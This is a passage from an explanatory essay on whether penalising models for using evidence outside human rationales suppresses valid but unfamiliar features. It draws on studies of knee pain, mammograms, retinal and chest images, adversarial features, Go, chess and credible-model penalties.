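If the human rationale lowered accuracy on new generators and the extended rationale restored it, the loss would come from excluding the feature. If accuracy stayed low with the extended rationale, harder training would be the more likely cause. Random rationales would show the effect of regularisation. Researchers should also check beforehand that people judge the faces as accurately from the marked parts as from the whole image, to rule out careless omissions.

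Accuracy alone would not show whether a model still relied on the frequency trace, because the model might compensate with other evidence. The researchers would also have to remove the trace from test images and measure how much each model's predictions changed. If a model no longer relied on the trace, retraining its final layer could show whether it had failed to learn the trace or had learned it but stopped using it.

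## Do models use valid information that people cannot perceive?

That experiment requires a valid feature that a model can use but people do not recognise. If no such features existed, a penalty would have nothing to suppress, and the third view would matter little. The best evidence that they exist comes from medicine, image recognition and the board game Go. None of the models in these studies was trained with an explanation penalty, so the results show what information a penalty could suppress but not how much it would.

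### Knee pain that the standard grade misses

Osteoarthritis damages the joints, and radiologists judge its severity in the knee with the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, a scale from 0 to 4. Doctors developed the grade decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or from something inside the knee that the grade doesn't measure.

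Researchers tested these explanations with X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US study of people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. They trained a network to predict the pain patients reported in each knee, rather than the grade a radiologist gave it. They trained it on 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 patients and tested it on 11,320 from another 1,295 patients. The pain score runs from 0 to 100, and lower scores mean more pain.

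To measure how much of the racial gap in pain each measure of severity could explain, they fitted this equation:

pain score = a + b × group + c × severity

Here b is the gap that remains between groups whose knees look equally bad. The researchers did the same for patients with lower incomes and those without a college degree.

| Gap in pain score | No measure of severity | Radiologists' grade | Network's prediction |
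|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Education | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The standard grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the network's prediction accounted for 43%, so the X-rays contained evidence about pain that the grade left out.

The network was using something that the radiologists' records did not contain, rather than just combining familiar signs in a better way. Besides the grade, radiologists had recorded 18 other features of the X-rays, such as bony spurs and narrowing of the joint. Together, these 19 measures explained 73% of the variation in the network's predictions. But when the researchers held all 19 constant, the predictions were as strongly related to pain as before, with a coefficient of 0.95, compared with 0.94 without these controls.

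The researchers also checked for shortcuts. The coefficient fell only to 0.83 when they controlled for race, income and education, and to 0.77 when they controlled for the recruitment site, body mass index, age, sex and several other factors. They then trained networks on four of the study's five sites and tested them on the fifth, where a shortcut tied to one of the training sites would not help. On average, these networks explained 13% of the variation in pain at the new site, compared with 10% for the grade, and accounted for 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7%.

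Even at familiar sites, the network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, and all five sites belonged to one study. Nobody knows which feature the network used, so it is unclear whether radiologists can't see it or can see it but don't grade it. When the researchers covered parts of an X-ray to see how the prediction changed, the most influential areas were the joint space and its surroundings. If the feature lies there, a radiologist's outline of the joint would include it, so a penalty on everything outside the outline would not suppress it.

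The choice of label could exclude the feature more easily. When the researchers trained the same kind of network to predict the grade, its predictions explained 87% of the variation in grades. That network had learned to reproduce a human judgement that explains only 10% of the variation in pain.

Human knowledge still played a part in the network that predicted pain. Its training loss also rewarded it for predicting the 19 recorded features:

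loss = (pain − predicted pain)² + λ Σⱼ (featureⱼ − predicted featureⱼ)²

The second term encourages the network to learn what radiologists look for. Unlike an explanation penalty on everything they did not mark, it does not directly penalise the use of other evidence.

How much of the racial gap the network's predictions accounted for also depended on which patients were in the training data. They accounted for 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did when the training data included no Black patients, and an average of 4.9 times as much with diverse training sets of the same size.

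### Fine detail in mammograms

The knee study compared a network with radiologists' written grades, whereas Makino and colleagues gave networks and radiologists the same blurred mammograms to read. Ten radiologists judged whether each breast in 720 exams contained a cancer. For each reading, the researchers randomly chose one of nine levels of blur, from none to severe. Each radiologist saw each exam only once, so nobody could remember a sharper version. Five networks judged every exam at every level.

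Because each radiologist saw each exam at only one level, Makino and colleagues used a statistical model to fill in the missing judgements and to isolate the effect of the blur:

probability of answering "cancer" = σ(b + μ + γ + ν)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The term b reflects the type of lesion, μ the individual exam and ν the individual reader's habits. The term γ is the effect of blur and has a separate value for each combination of blur level and lesion type. If γ is negative, blur makes readers less likely to report a cancer. The researchers also measured how well each group of readers still separated cancers from other cases.

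For microcalcifications, the tiny calcium deposits that can signal cancer, the radiologists got worse at separating the cases as mild blur increased, and then their performance levelled off. The networks held steady under mild blur and got worse under severe blur. This suggests that the radiologists and the networks were relying on different details.

Makino and colleagues tested whether severe blur had hurt the networks only because they had never seen blurred images. They trained new networks on images with the same blur as the test images. These networks still did worse on microcalcifications when the blur was severe, so the blur had removed information that mattered. As the first section noted, it is still unknown whether that information is a new sign of disease or spurious.

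For soft tissue lesions, such as masses, blur had almost no effect on the radiologists but made the networks much worse. Blurring only the area outside the radiologists' marked regions did about as much harm as blurring the whole image, so the detail the networks used may have been scattered across the breast. After training on blurred images, networks separated cancers from other cases in such images about as well as networks trained and tested on sharp images did.

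Makino and colleagues call the fine detail in soft tissue lesions clearly spurious because neither radiologists nor retrained networks needed it. But unneeded evidence can still be valid, for instance when it repeats what other evidence shows. Blurring an image also doesn't test whether its fine detail would still predict cancer at another hospital.

Their own explanation makes the label less certain. They suspect that the networks relied on the borders of lesions, while the radiologists relied more on the bright areas inside. If they are right, the networks relied too heavily on a real anatomical feature that dense breast tissue often hides, and could fail on patients with denser breasts than those they trained on. The soft tissue results also rest on only 30 malignant cases.

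Pooling the two types of lesion would have made radiologists and networks seem about equally sensitive to blur. Similar pooling could also hide a difference in a test of whether a penalty suppresses useful detail.

### Sex from the retina and race from X-rays

Networks can also identify facts about patients that specialists can't see in the same images. Eye specialists do no better than chance at telling a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained a network on such photographs in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* reports that this network trained on 1,779,020 images and could tell a patient's sex with an AUC of 0.97.

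Researchers have since found that some of this signal comes from features people can name. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes a simple statistical model that identified the sex of young adults with an AUC of 0.779. It used only known measurements, such as the angles of blood vessels and the position and shape of the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Women's optic discs tended to be more oval, for example, and one of their retinal arteries tended to run closer to the centre of vision. The network's AUC of 0.97 may be higher because it uses features that nobody has named, but the network also had far more data, and the two figures come from different groups of people.

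At least part of such a signal appears to carry over to photographs from other clinics. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) trained a model on 175,825 photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, a review, reports that the model's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on photographs from another source. That is still well above chance, but the review describes the model's clinical usefulness as unclear.

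The results for race are more surprising, because radiologists had generally assumed that medical images do not reveal it. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUC was 0.91–0.99 on X-rays, 0.87–0.96 on chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms. It stayed high on data from other hospitals.

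Gichoya and colleagues tried to find the features that let the networks predict race, but could not identify any that explained the results. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55. A patient's diagnoses gave at most 0.61, as did breast density combined with age. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Removing bone density information from chest X-rays left the AUC for Black patients at about 0.95. In most cases, a network did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with all of it. Networks could still predict race from images filtered until no anatomy was discernible.

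*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* trained networks on ultrasound videos of the heart. Predictions of age and sex carried over to other institutions, but predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well. The experiments suggest that the networks inferred race from confounders that differ between racial groups in large populations. This doesn't explain the X-ray results, which did carry over, but it shows that a network can appear to detect an attribute when it is detecting something associated with it.

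An attribute that a network can read is useful medical evidence only if it adds to what the clinic already knows and bears on the diagnosis. A doctor can usually learn a patient's sex from the medical record, so a network that reads it from the retina adds nothing. Sex is relevant to BNP, a heart hormone that tends to be higher in women. Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal construct. Its links with disease can depend on living conditions and access to care, which differ between places, so a network that uses race to make a diagnosis may be using a shortcut.

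A network may learn such information without being trained to. In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the X-ray study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained a network to detect disease, froze it, and then trained a new final layer to predict race from its internal features. The new layer identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86. The network may not have used this information to detect disease. If it did, and misdiagnosed Black patients as a result, a radiologist looking at the same X-rays would have no way to notice.

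Training on human rationales would not easily stop a model from detecting a patient's race, because even the area inside an outline of the heart might contain enough of the signal to reveal it. For the same reason, such training might not stop a model from using a valid texture that was spread across the whole image.

### Image features that mean nothing to people

Medical images rarely let researchers separate what people can see from what they can't. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found a way to do this with ordinary photographs. An adversarial example is an image with a change too small for people to notice that makes a network give the wrong answer. For instance, the network may classify a photograph as a cat when people still see a dog. Ilyas and colleagues argued that the change often adds real but imperceptible evidence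 of a cat, whereas many researchers had treated such errors as quirks of the network.

They start by defining a feature f as any function that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it stays useful after an opponent makes the worst small change δ to each image:

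average of the minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature is useful on normal images, but an opponent can cancel or reverse it with a change that people don't notice.

To test whether networks can learn from such features alone, Ilyas and colleagues relabeled a set of training images in four steps:

1. They took a photograph, such as one of a dog, and chose a target class, such as "cat".
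2. They made a tiny change to the photograph so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat.
3. They labeled the changed photograph "cat", although it still looked like a dog.
4. After doing this for the whole training set, they trained a new network on the results and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabeled. In one version, the researchers chose each target class at random, so the labels had almost no relation to what people could see in the images. In the other, every class had a fixed target, so all the dogs might be labeled "cat". A network that learned from visible features in this version would classify real dogs as cats and get nearly every test image wrong. The table shows percentage accuracy on normal test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and from a simplified version of ImageNet,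 a larger collection.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Relabeled, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Relabeled, fixed targets | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10. The networks did far better, although they had trained on images that a person would consider mislabeled. The results with fixed targets are stronger evidence, because the visible features pointed to the wrong answers. With random targets, a small part of the accuracy could come from visible features, since the tiny changes may affect those slightly too.

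The features also seem to belong to the photographs rather than to one particular network. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the images with fixed targets. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original network, as one would expect if different networks tend to learn the same features.

Non-robust features do not explain every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples "adversarial bugs" if they fool a network without adding or removing features of the data. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that such examples exist and that a new network trained on them can't learn to classify normal images. Their claim requires only that useful non-robust features exist, and the relabeling experiment supports this.

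A more serious objection is that such fragile evidence may not be worth keeping. Suppose pictures of cats carry a faint pattern that makes each of 10,000 pixels one brightness level lighter or darker than in a picture of a dog. Nobody would see this, but a network that adds up all the pixels could use it to recognise cats. Changing each pixel by one level could erase the pattern, and a different camera or file format might too. The test images in the experiment came from the same collections as the training images, so the results do not show whether the features would survive such a change. They could be valid features of cats, or shortcuts that depend on how people collected and processed the photographs.

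The faintness of such features also matters for explanation penalties. Compare the pattern, moved to an X-ray, with a side marker that covers 100 pixels and changes each by 100 brightness levels. Suppose that both lie outside a radiologist's outline, and that a linear model uses one of them to change its output by 1. The smallest possible sum of squared gradients is then 1 divided by the sum of the squared brightness changes:

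- side marker: 1 / (100 × 100²) = 0.000001
- faint pattern: 1 / (10,000 × 1²) = 0.0001

The gradient penalty is 100 times as large for relying on the faint pattern as for relying on the marker. These numbers are invented, and deep networks are not linear, but the reason is general. A model must be very sensitive to a faint feature to use it, and the penalty grows with sensitivity. A gradient penalty on everything outside the rationale may therefore suppress an obvious shortcut less than it suppresses evidence too faint for people to see.

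Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that a network's explanations can't be both faithful and meaningful to people as long as the network relies on non-robust features. Training that makes the explanations look sensible may simply hide predictive features that the network uses. To get a model that people can understand, one would have to change what it learns.

They showed that this is possible by building a second training set that kept mainly the features used by a robust network, which had been trained on adversarial examples with their correct labels. An ordinary network trained on this set became fairly accurate and much harder to fool. Whether robustness reduces accuracy depends on the task. In one simple mathematical model, they prove that robust training makes a classifier less sensitive to some useful evidence, so it can't be the most accurate. In a similar case, a classifier can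 be both perfectly robust and perfectly accurate.

### Go without human moves

It is easy to check whether a way of playing Go works, because the rules decide who wins. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues used the game to compare learning from people with learning from results. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, was given only the rules and started by playing randomly. Its network takes a board position and gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win.

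AlphaGo Zero trained by playing against itself. Before each move, it ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, guided by the network. This search produced a new set of move probabilities, π, which were usually better than the network's own. Training then moved the network towards the results of the search and of the game:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is 1 if the player to move won the game and −1 if that player lost. The last term keeps the parameters θ small. As the network improved, the search improved too, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

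For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on human games, most of them by amateurs. They used the same loss with less weight on the first term, and set π to 1 for the move the human played and 0 for every other move. This network correctly predicted 54.3% of the moves in a set of professional games, while AlphaGo Zero's network predicted 49.0% after three days of training. Yet AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player, and beat the human-trained program within its first 24 hours of training.

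AlphaGo Zero was also better at predicting who would win the professional games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 compared with 0.207. (These figures come from the paper's results table; its main text reverses the comparison.) So it predicted professionals' moves less accurately but was better at judging the positions they reached. It rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later came to prefer previously unknown variations.

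However, AlphaGo Master, another version of the program, began by learning from human games and went well beyond what its human teachers knew once self-play training rewarded winning. It won all 60 of its online games against the strongest professionals. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89 games to 11. Starting from human play may have held AlphaGo Master back, but the two programs also differed in other ways, including some features that people had designed for AlphaGo Master.

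Go is an unusually favourable case. The program could create as many games as it needed (4.9 million in the first three days), and the rules were the same in training and in play. A hospital can't collect millions of new cases on demand to test whether an unfamiliar texture predicts disease. People can also perceive every stone on a Go board, though they had missed what some positions meant.

Training a network to imitate human moves treats any move the human did not make as an error, even if it would win the game. Training with an explanation penalty would still reward winning, but would discourage the network from relying on stones that a professional did not mention. Silver and colleagues did not test such a penalty, which might restrict play much less than imitation does. A new corner sequence can depend on the same few stones as an old one, so a network could avoid the penalty and still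 find moves that no professional had considered.

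## How can a valid unfamiliar feature be told from a shortcut?

A Go program that plays an unfamiliar move soon wins or loses the game, but a hospital that gets an unfamiliar prediction may wait years to learn whether it was right. If outside tests can distinguish valid features from shortcuts, developers can let a model use whatever predicts the outcome and then remove the features that fail, instead of limiting it to features people recognise. If no test can do this, it may be prudent to exclude every feature people don't recognise and accept the loss of the valid ones.

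### Two predictions that rested on confounds

In 2020, many researchers built networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee audited such networks in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). Their department at the University of Washington, the Allen School (2021), explains that they were suspicious because the disease was new and data were scarce, so all the positive X-rays could come from one collection and all the negative ones from another. "Has COVID-19" and "comes from the first collection" then describe the same images, and the labels can't distinguish the two rules. Janizek calls this worst-case confounding, and says the usual techniques for weakening a partial association don't work when the association is perfect.

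The team trained hundreds of networks to detect COVID-19, each a slight variation on a typical published design. The networks did well on held-back X-rays from the original data, but their accuracy fell by half on X-rays from elsewhere. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* describes how the team looked for the cause. Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs and sometimes text, arrows or the corners of the image. The team then used other networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The altered images usually fooled the original networks, so the alterations must have included features those networks relied on. Finally, the team swapped the written markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and found that the networks' performance depended on them.

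In the second case, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from a knee X-ray whether a patient avoided beer or refried beans. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives the AUC as 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. The researchers knew from the start that something was wrong, because they had chosen labels that a knee shouldn't reveal. The networks could also learn to predict the year of an X-ray, and differences between sites and X-ray machines also helped them. When the researchers tried to remove such differences, the networks found others. Hill says in Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* that a network prevented from learning one element "will instead learn another it previously ignored".

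Some of the beer signal may have a plausible explanation, because an X-ray can reveal a person's sex and build, and both may be related to drinking habits. But if the label had been early dementia, readers could have mistaken an AUC of 0.73 for a discovery.

The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which also supplied the data for the network that predicted knee pain. That network could have used the same traces of equipment, so its results on a site left out of training matter much more than its results on sites included in training.

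### Testing at new hospitals

Testing a network at another hospital can show that a feature isn't specific to the place where the network was trained. The COVID-19 networks failed this test. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on a second collection, from a single region, which they had expected to be less confounded. Those networks lost a similar amount of accuracy on outside data, so using a more uniform source did not prevent the problem.

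Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a shortcut can work at every hospital that follows the same practice. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) lists chest drains among the documented shortcuts for a collapsed lung, which doctors everywhere treat by inserting a drain. As an invented example, suppose 80% of patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain when they are X-rayed, and 2% of other patients have one. A network that detects only drains would have an AUC of (0.80 + 0.98) / 2 = 0.89 at every hospital with these rates. Among patients without a drain, who still need a diagnosis, it would do no better than chance. Testing on those patients alone would expose the shortcut, but someone would first have to think of drains as a possible shortcut.

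A valid feature can also fail at a new hospital, so it can be mistaken for a shortcut. Korot and colleagues trained a network to identify sex from retinal photographs, and it was less accurate on 252 photographs from an eye hospital. Its accuracy there was 85.4% in healthy eyes but 69.4% in eyes with disease at the fovea, the centre of vision. Disease had probably obscured evidence that was still valid, which could not be seen from the average accuracy alone.

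DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases. The hospital then no longer perfectly predicts whether a case is positive, though this doesn't remove confounds within each hospital.

### Removing a feature, and why a heat map isn't enough

Removing or altering a feature tests whether a network relies on it. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) tested whole regions this way, using 93,203 chest X-rays. They trained networks on full images, on images with the lungs covered, and on images showing only the lungs. With a rectangle over the lungs in both training and testing, a network could still detect fluid around the lungs with an AUC of at least 0.85. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray scored 0.72. For pneumonia, the network scored at least 0.74 and the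 simple model 0.60.

Networks trained on full images did better with the lungs covered than with only the lungs visible. Sourget and colleagues suspect shortcuts. The result could also arise because fluid can show outside the outline of the lungs, or because the networks are unfamiliar with images of cut-out lungs. These explanations fit pneumonia less well, because the disease is inside the lungs.

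These tests can show that a network relies on a feature, but not whether the feature is valid, because removing good evidence also changes the network's output. DeGrave and colleagues already knew that text isn't a symptom when they swapped text markers, but nobody knows whether an undescribed texture is one. To test that, researchers would have to train one network with the texture and another without it, then compare them at several new hospitals. If the network trained without the texture does worse, the texture probably carried information that was valid at those hospitals.

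A saliency map, or heat map of attributions, provides even less. Sourget and colleagues also trained networks to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, on 1,345 retinal photographs. Doctors look for it at the optic disc, and the networks seemed to do the same. The AUC was 0.78 with only the disc visible and 0.58 with the disc covered. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images, the AUC of the network trained on discs alone rose to 1.0. It was relying on the size of the disc, which isn't a sign of glaucoma by itself. A map highlighting the disc would have looked right even though the network was using the wrong feature of the disc.

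*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) tested a well-known claim about Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. Saliency maps of a trained program highlighted the area around a tunnel through the bricks, so observers inferred that the program had learned to aim at tunnels. When Atrey and colleagues moved the tunnel sideways, the highlighting did not follow it. They also collected 46 claims that other researchers had based on saliency maps of game-playing programs. Only three came with any further experimental evidence.

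The difficulty is worse for unfamiliar features. A saliency map that highlights the chest wall would look the same whether the network was using tissue that matters or a trace of the X-ray machine. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* (2026) points out that even the network that predicted refried beans had saliency maps.

### Outcomes and randomised trials

If the label is an outcome, such as survival or the pain patients reported in the knee pain study, researchers can check a feature against something other than a specialist's opinion. This removes the experts' blind spots but not other confounds. Confounds predicted the beer and bean labels, for example, even though those labels also came from patients rather than radiologists. Outcomes also depend on treatment, which is why asthma looked protective in the pneumonia records.

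A randomised trial can catch shortcuts that rely on signs of treatment. Researchers could decide at random which patients' doctors see a model's prediction, then compare the patients' health. This would expose the drain detector that passed at every hospital, because telling a doctor about a collapsed lung that the doctor has already drained does not help the patient. Randomising how data is collected can also remove shortcuts. If a hospital assigned patients to its X-ray machines at random, the traces each machine leaves on its images would carry no information about disease.

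However, a trial of a whole model doesn't show which of its features helped. To test one feature, researchers would need to compare versions of the model with and without it, which takes more patients. An average benefit can also hide a group of patients for whom the model fails. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* reports that of 41 randomised trials of machine learning, only 7% gave details of the model's errors. Trials are also slow, so they suit a few promising features better than the thousands a network may contain.

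### A mechanism found afterwards

Researchers can also ask why a feature would predict the outcome. A change in tissue might plausibly affect the heart, while a side marker would not. But plausible mechanisms are easy to find and often wrong. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* gives two examples from medicine. Doctors gave heart attack patients drugs against irregular heartbeats, expecting to prevent deaths, but the drugs increased them. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this would stop cancer returning, until clinical trials disproved it.

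A feature of bowel cancer provides an example of better support. *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* describes a network that predicted survival from images of tumour tissue. The image patches it associated with the highest risk showed tumour next to fat. The researchers offered several explanations: the fat might be a sign of obesity or bowel inflammation, fat cells might help the cancer, or the pattern might reflect how the tumour spreads at its edge. They also warned that differences in treatment could have confounded the result. Having several possible explanations was a reason for caution at that stage.

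*Deep learning-based H&E-derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* (2026) later examined more than 4,000 patients from four international groups and found contact between tumour and fat more often in those a network had rated high-risk. Pathologists had also identified a similar sign by eye. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* (2026) pooled the studies of that sign and reported that it overlaps substantially with the network's feature and predicts worse outcomes. In a related task, *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* found that machine-learned tissue features were still associated with the spread of cancer in outside data after controlling for known risk factors.

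The agreement with pathologists is much stronger evidence against a shortcut than the network's accuracy alone, because a person looking at tissue is unlikely to pick up the same scanner trace as a network. It doesn't rule out confounding by treatment, since all the pooled studies used existing records.

### How accurate the tests must be

The earlier worked example can give a rough idea of when exclusion is prudent. It had a known feature C, a valid unrecognised feature V and a shortcut S. A model restricted to C had an error of 1 after the shift. Suppose that developers use a test to decide which of V and S to keep. If they rightly keep V, the error is 0.5. If they wrongly keep S, the model estimates the hidden cause as 0.8 × S, and its error after the shift is

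1 + 0.8² × 1.25 = 1.8

If the test is right with probability p, the expected error is 0.5p + 1.8(1 − p). This is below 1 when p exceeds about 0.62, so a test only moderately better than chance would justify keeping one of the features.

Real decisions are harder than this example, which guarantees that exactly one of the two features is valid. A network trained on X-rays may have many shortcuts for each valid feature. One large error may also do more harm than many small errors that add up to the same total. And developers can't always separate the features to test them.

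Excluding unfamiliar features is easiest to defend when developers have no good way to test them, as with the first COVID-19 datasets. Even then, restricting a model to the outlined lungs would not have excluded a scanner's noise pattern within that area. The case for excluding every unfamiliar feature is much weaker when developers have data from several hospitals and can follow patients' outcomes.

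### Teaching people to see sex in the retina

If people can learn to see a feature, they can add it to their rationales, and training on those rationales need not exclude it. Teaching people the feature can show whether it is beyond human perception or merely unnoticed, but not whether it is valid. A radiologist could learn to recognize a hospital's side markers in a few minutes, even though they are a shortcut.

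Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*. They trained a network to tell sex from photographs of healthy retinas, then studied its saliency maps and photographs altered to make the network classify them as more male or more female. From these they drew 14 testable hypotheses, such as "the optic disc is larger in males". Nine held in 100 new photographs, and five of those held in another 400. The maps were useful for suggesting hypotheses, but nine of the 14 failed one of the two tests.

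According to the five that survived, the blood vessels in male retinas are longer, have more branches and branching points, and cover more of the upper outer retina, and the ring around the optic disc is darker. The differences are small. Men averaged 351 vessel branches and women 335, with a standard deviation of about 60 in each group.

The researchers then tested 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of such photographs. Each participant saw 100 pairs of retinas, one male and one female, and tried to pick the male one. They then had about 15 minutes of training, with a short presentation on the differences and 50 practice pairs with feedback, before judging 100 pairs again without feedback. The ophthalmologists' accuracy rose from 51.6% to 65.9% and the others' from 52.0% to 66.2%. The ophthalmologists' experience gave them no advantage before or after the training, which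 suggests that the hard part was finding the features rather than applying them.

Both groups had therefore missed something they could see. But no group practised with feedback without also seeing the presentation, so it isn't clear how much the two groups learned from the network's features and how much from the practice pairs.

The result also leaves much of the signal unexplained. Getting 66% of random pairs right corresponds to an AUC of 0.66. Delavari and colleagues' network scored 0.73 on photographs from the same hospital, and Poplin and colleagues' network, trained on far more data, scored 0.97. People learned most of what the first network could do. The rest of the second network's signal may be invisible to people, or it may consist of more features that nobody has looked for.

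### Teaching chess concepts to grandmasters

In chess, as in Go, players can see everything on the board. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ideas that human players had missed in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They represented a concept as a direction v in the network's internal features. For a given position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected, and solved

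minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the internal features after t moves of the chosen and the rejected line. The constraint makes the concept stronger in the chosen line throughout, and minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of absolute values, keeps the concept simple. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.)

To find which directions represented teachable concepts, Schut and colleagues trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each concept and checked whether it then chose the stronger version's moves in new positions. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's own games did not represent those concepts consistently better than human games did.

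Four leading grandmasters then each attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts. They studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The counts in the last column follow from the percentages and the size of each puzzle set.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in puzzles |
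|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 3 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 2 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 1 of 16 |

All four grandmasters improved, but their gains total 11 puzzles. The study had no control group, and the later puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have become better at guessing AlphaZero's style without understanding the concepts.

The grandmasters' comments are more informative. They described some of the ideas as new or unnatural, such as gaining space by advancing a pawn that shelters the king. One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on a concept before studying it and two of four afterwards. On another concept, playing for space while behind in material, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it in a new position afterwards. In the final round, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes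 but played something else, still judging the move by the principles they already knew.

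## Can training favour human reasons without excluding others?

A model that may use only reasons people endorse is limited to familiar principles, as the grandmasters largely were. A milder design trains the model to prefer familiar reasons when they work as well as unfamiliar ones, but lets it use unfamiliar ones when they improve its performance. However, shortcuts also improve performance, at least on the training data, so the model could still learn them.

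### Preferring a known risk factor to its double

Hospital records often contain several variables that carry nearly the same information. An ordinary penalty on a model's weights picks among them without regard to what they mean, so it may keep an obscure billing code and drop the risk factor every doctor knows. Wang, Oh and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Credible Models*, designed a penalty for linear models that breaks such ties in favour of the known factor. They call it EYE, for "expert yielded estimates":

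penalty = u + √(u² + k²)

u is the sum of the absolute weights on variables experts have not listed, and k² is the sum of the squared weights on the variables they have listed. Training adds λ times this penalty to the prediction loss.

Suppose two variables are identical, experts have listed only one of them, and their weights must add up to 1. The penalty is 1 if all the weight is on the listed variable, about 1.21 if it is split equally, and 2 if it is all on the unlisted variable, so the listed variable gets all the weight. Doubling all the weights doubles the penalty, so this preference holds at any value of λ. A simpler formula that Wang and colleagues considered, which squares the weights of listed variables and takes the absolute values of the rest, could favour the unlisted variable at some settings.

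No listed variable can replace an unlisted one that has information of its own. If a model already has a weight of 1 on one listed variable, adding an unlisted variable with the same weight raises the penalty from 1 to 2.41, while adding a second listed variable raises it only to 1.41. Training keeps the unlisted variable if it lowers the prediction loss by more than it raises the penalty, so the model can keep a strong unrecognised feature but may lose a weak one.

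Wang and colleagues tried this on two medical tasks. One was to predict which patients would catch *Clostridium difficile*, a bowel infection, during a hospital stay. The data covered 143,602 stays at one US hospital, with 4,739 yes-or-no variables, of which experts had identified 264 as known risk factors. The other was to predict deaths among 4,000 intensive care patients, using 130 variables, 16 of them known. In the table, "match" measures how highly the known factors rank when all variables are sorted by the size of their weights. A score of 1 means they fill the top places.

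| Training | Infection, AUC | Infection, match | Death, AUC | Death, match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known factors only | 0.598 | 1 | 0.754 | 1 |
| EYE | 0.753 | 0.204 | 0.815 | 0.671 |
| L1 penalty on all variables | 0.760 | 0.032 | 0.823 | 0.131 |
| EYE with a shuffled list | 0.748 | 0.031 | 0.792 | 0.589 |

Restricting the infection model to known factors cost it most of its skill. EYE kept nearly all of it and still moved the known factors up the ranking. The shuffled list is a useful control, because it marked random variables as known. It hardly lowered the AUC for infection, so a wrong list does little harm there, but by the same token a right list does little for accuracy. (The high match for deaths with a shuffled list may reflect strong correlations between the variables, which Wang and colleagues suspect.)

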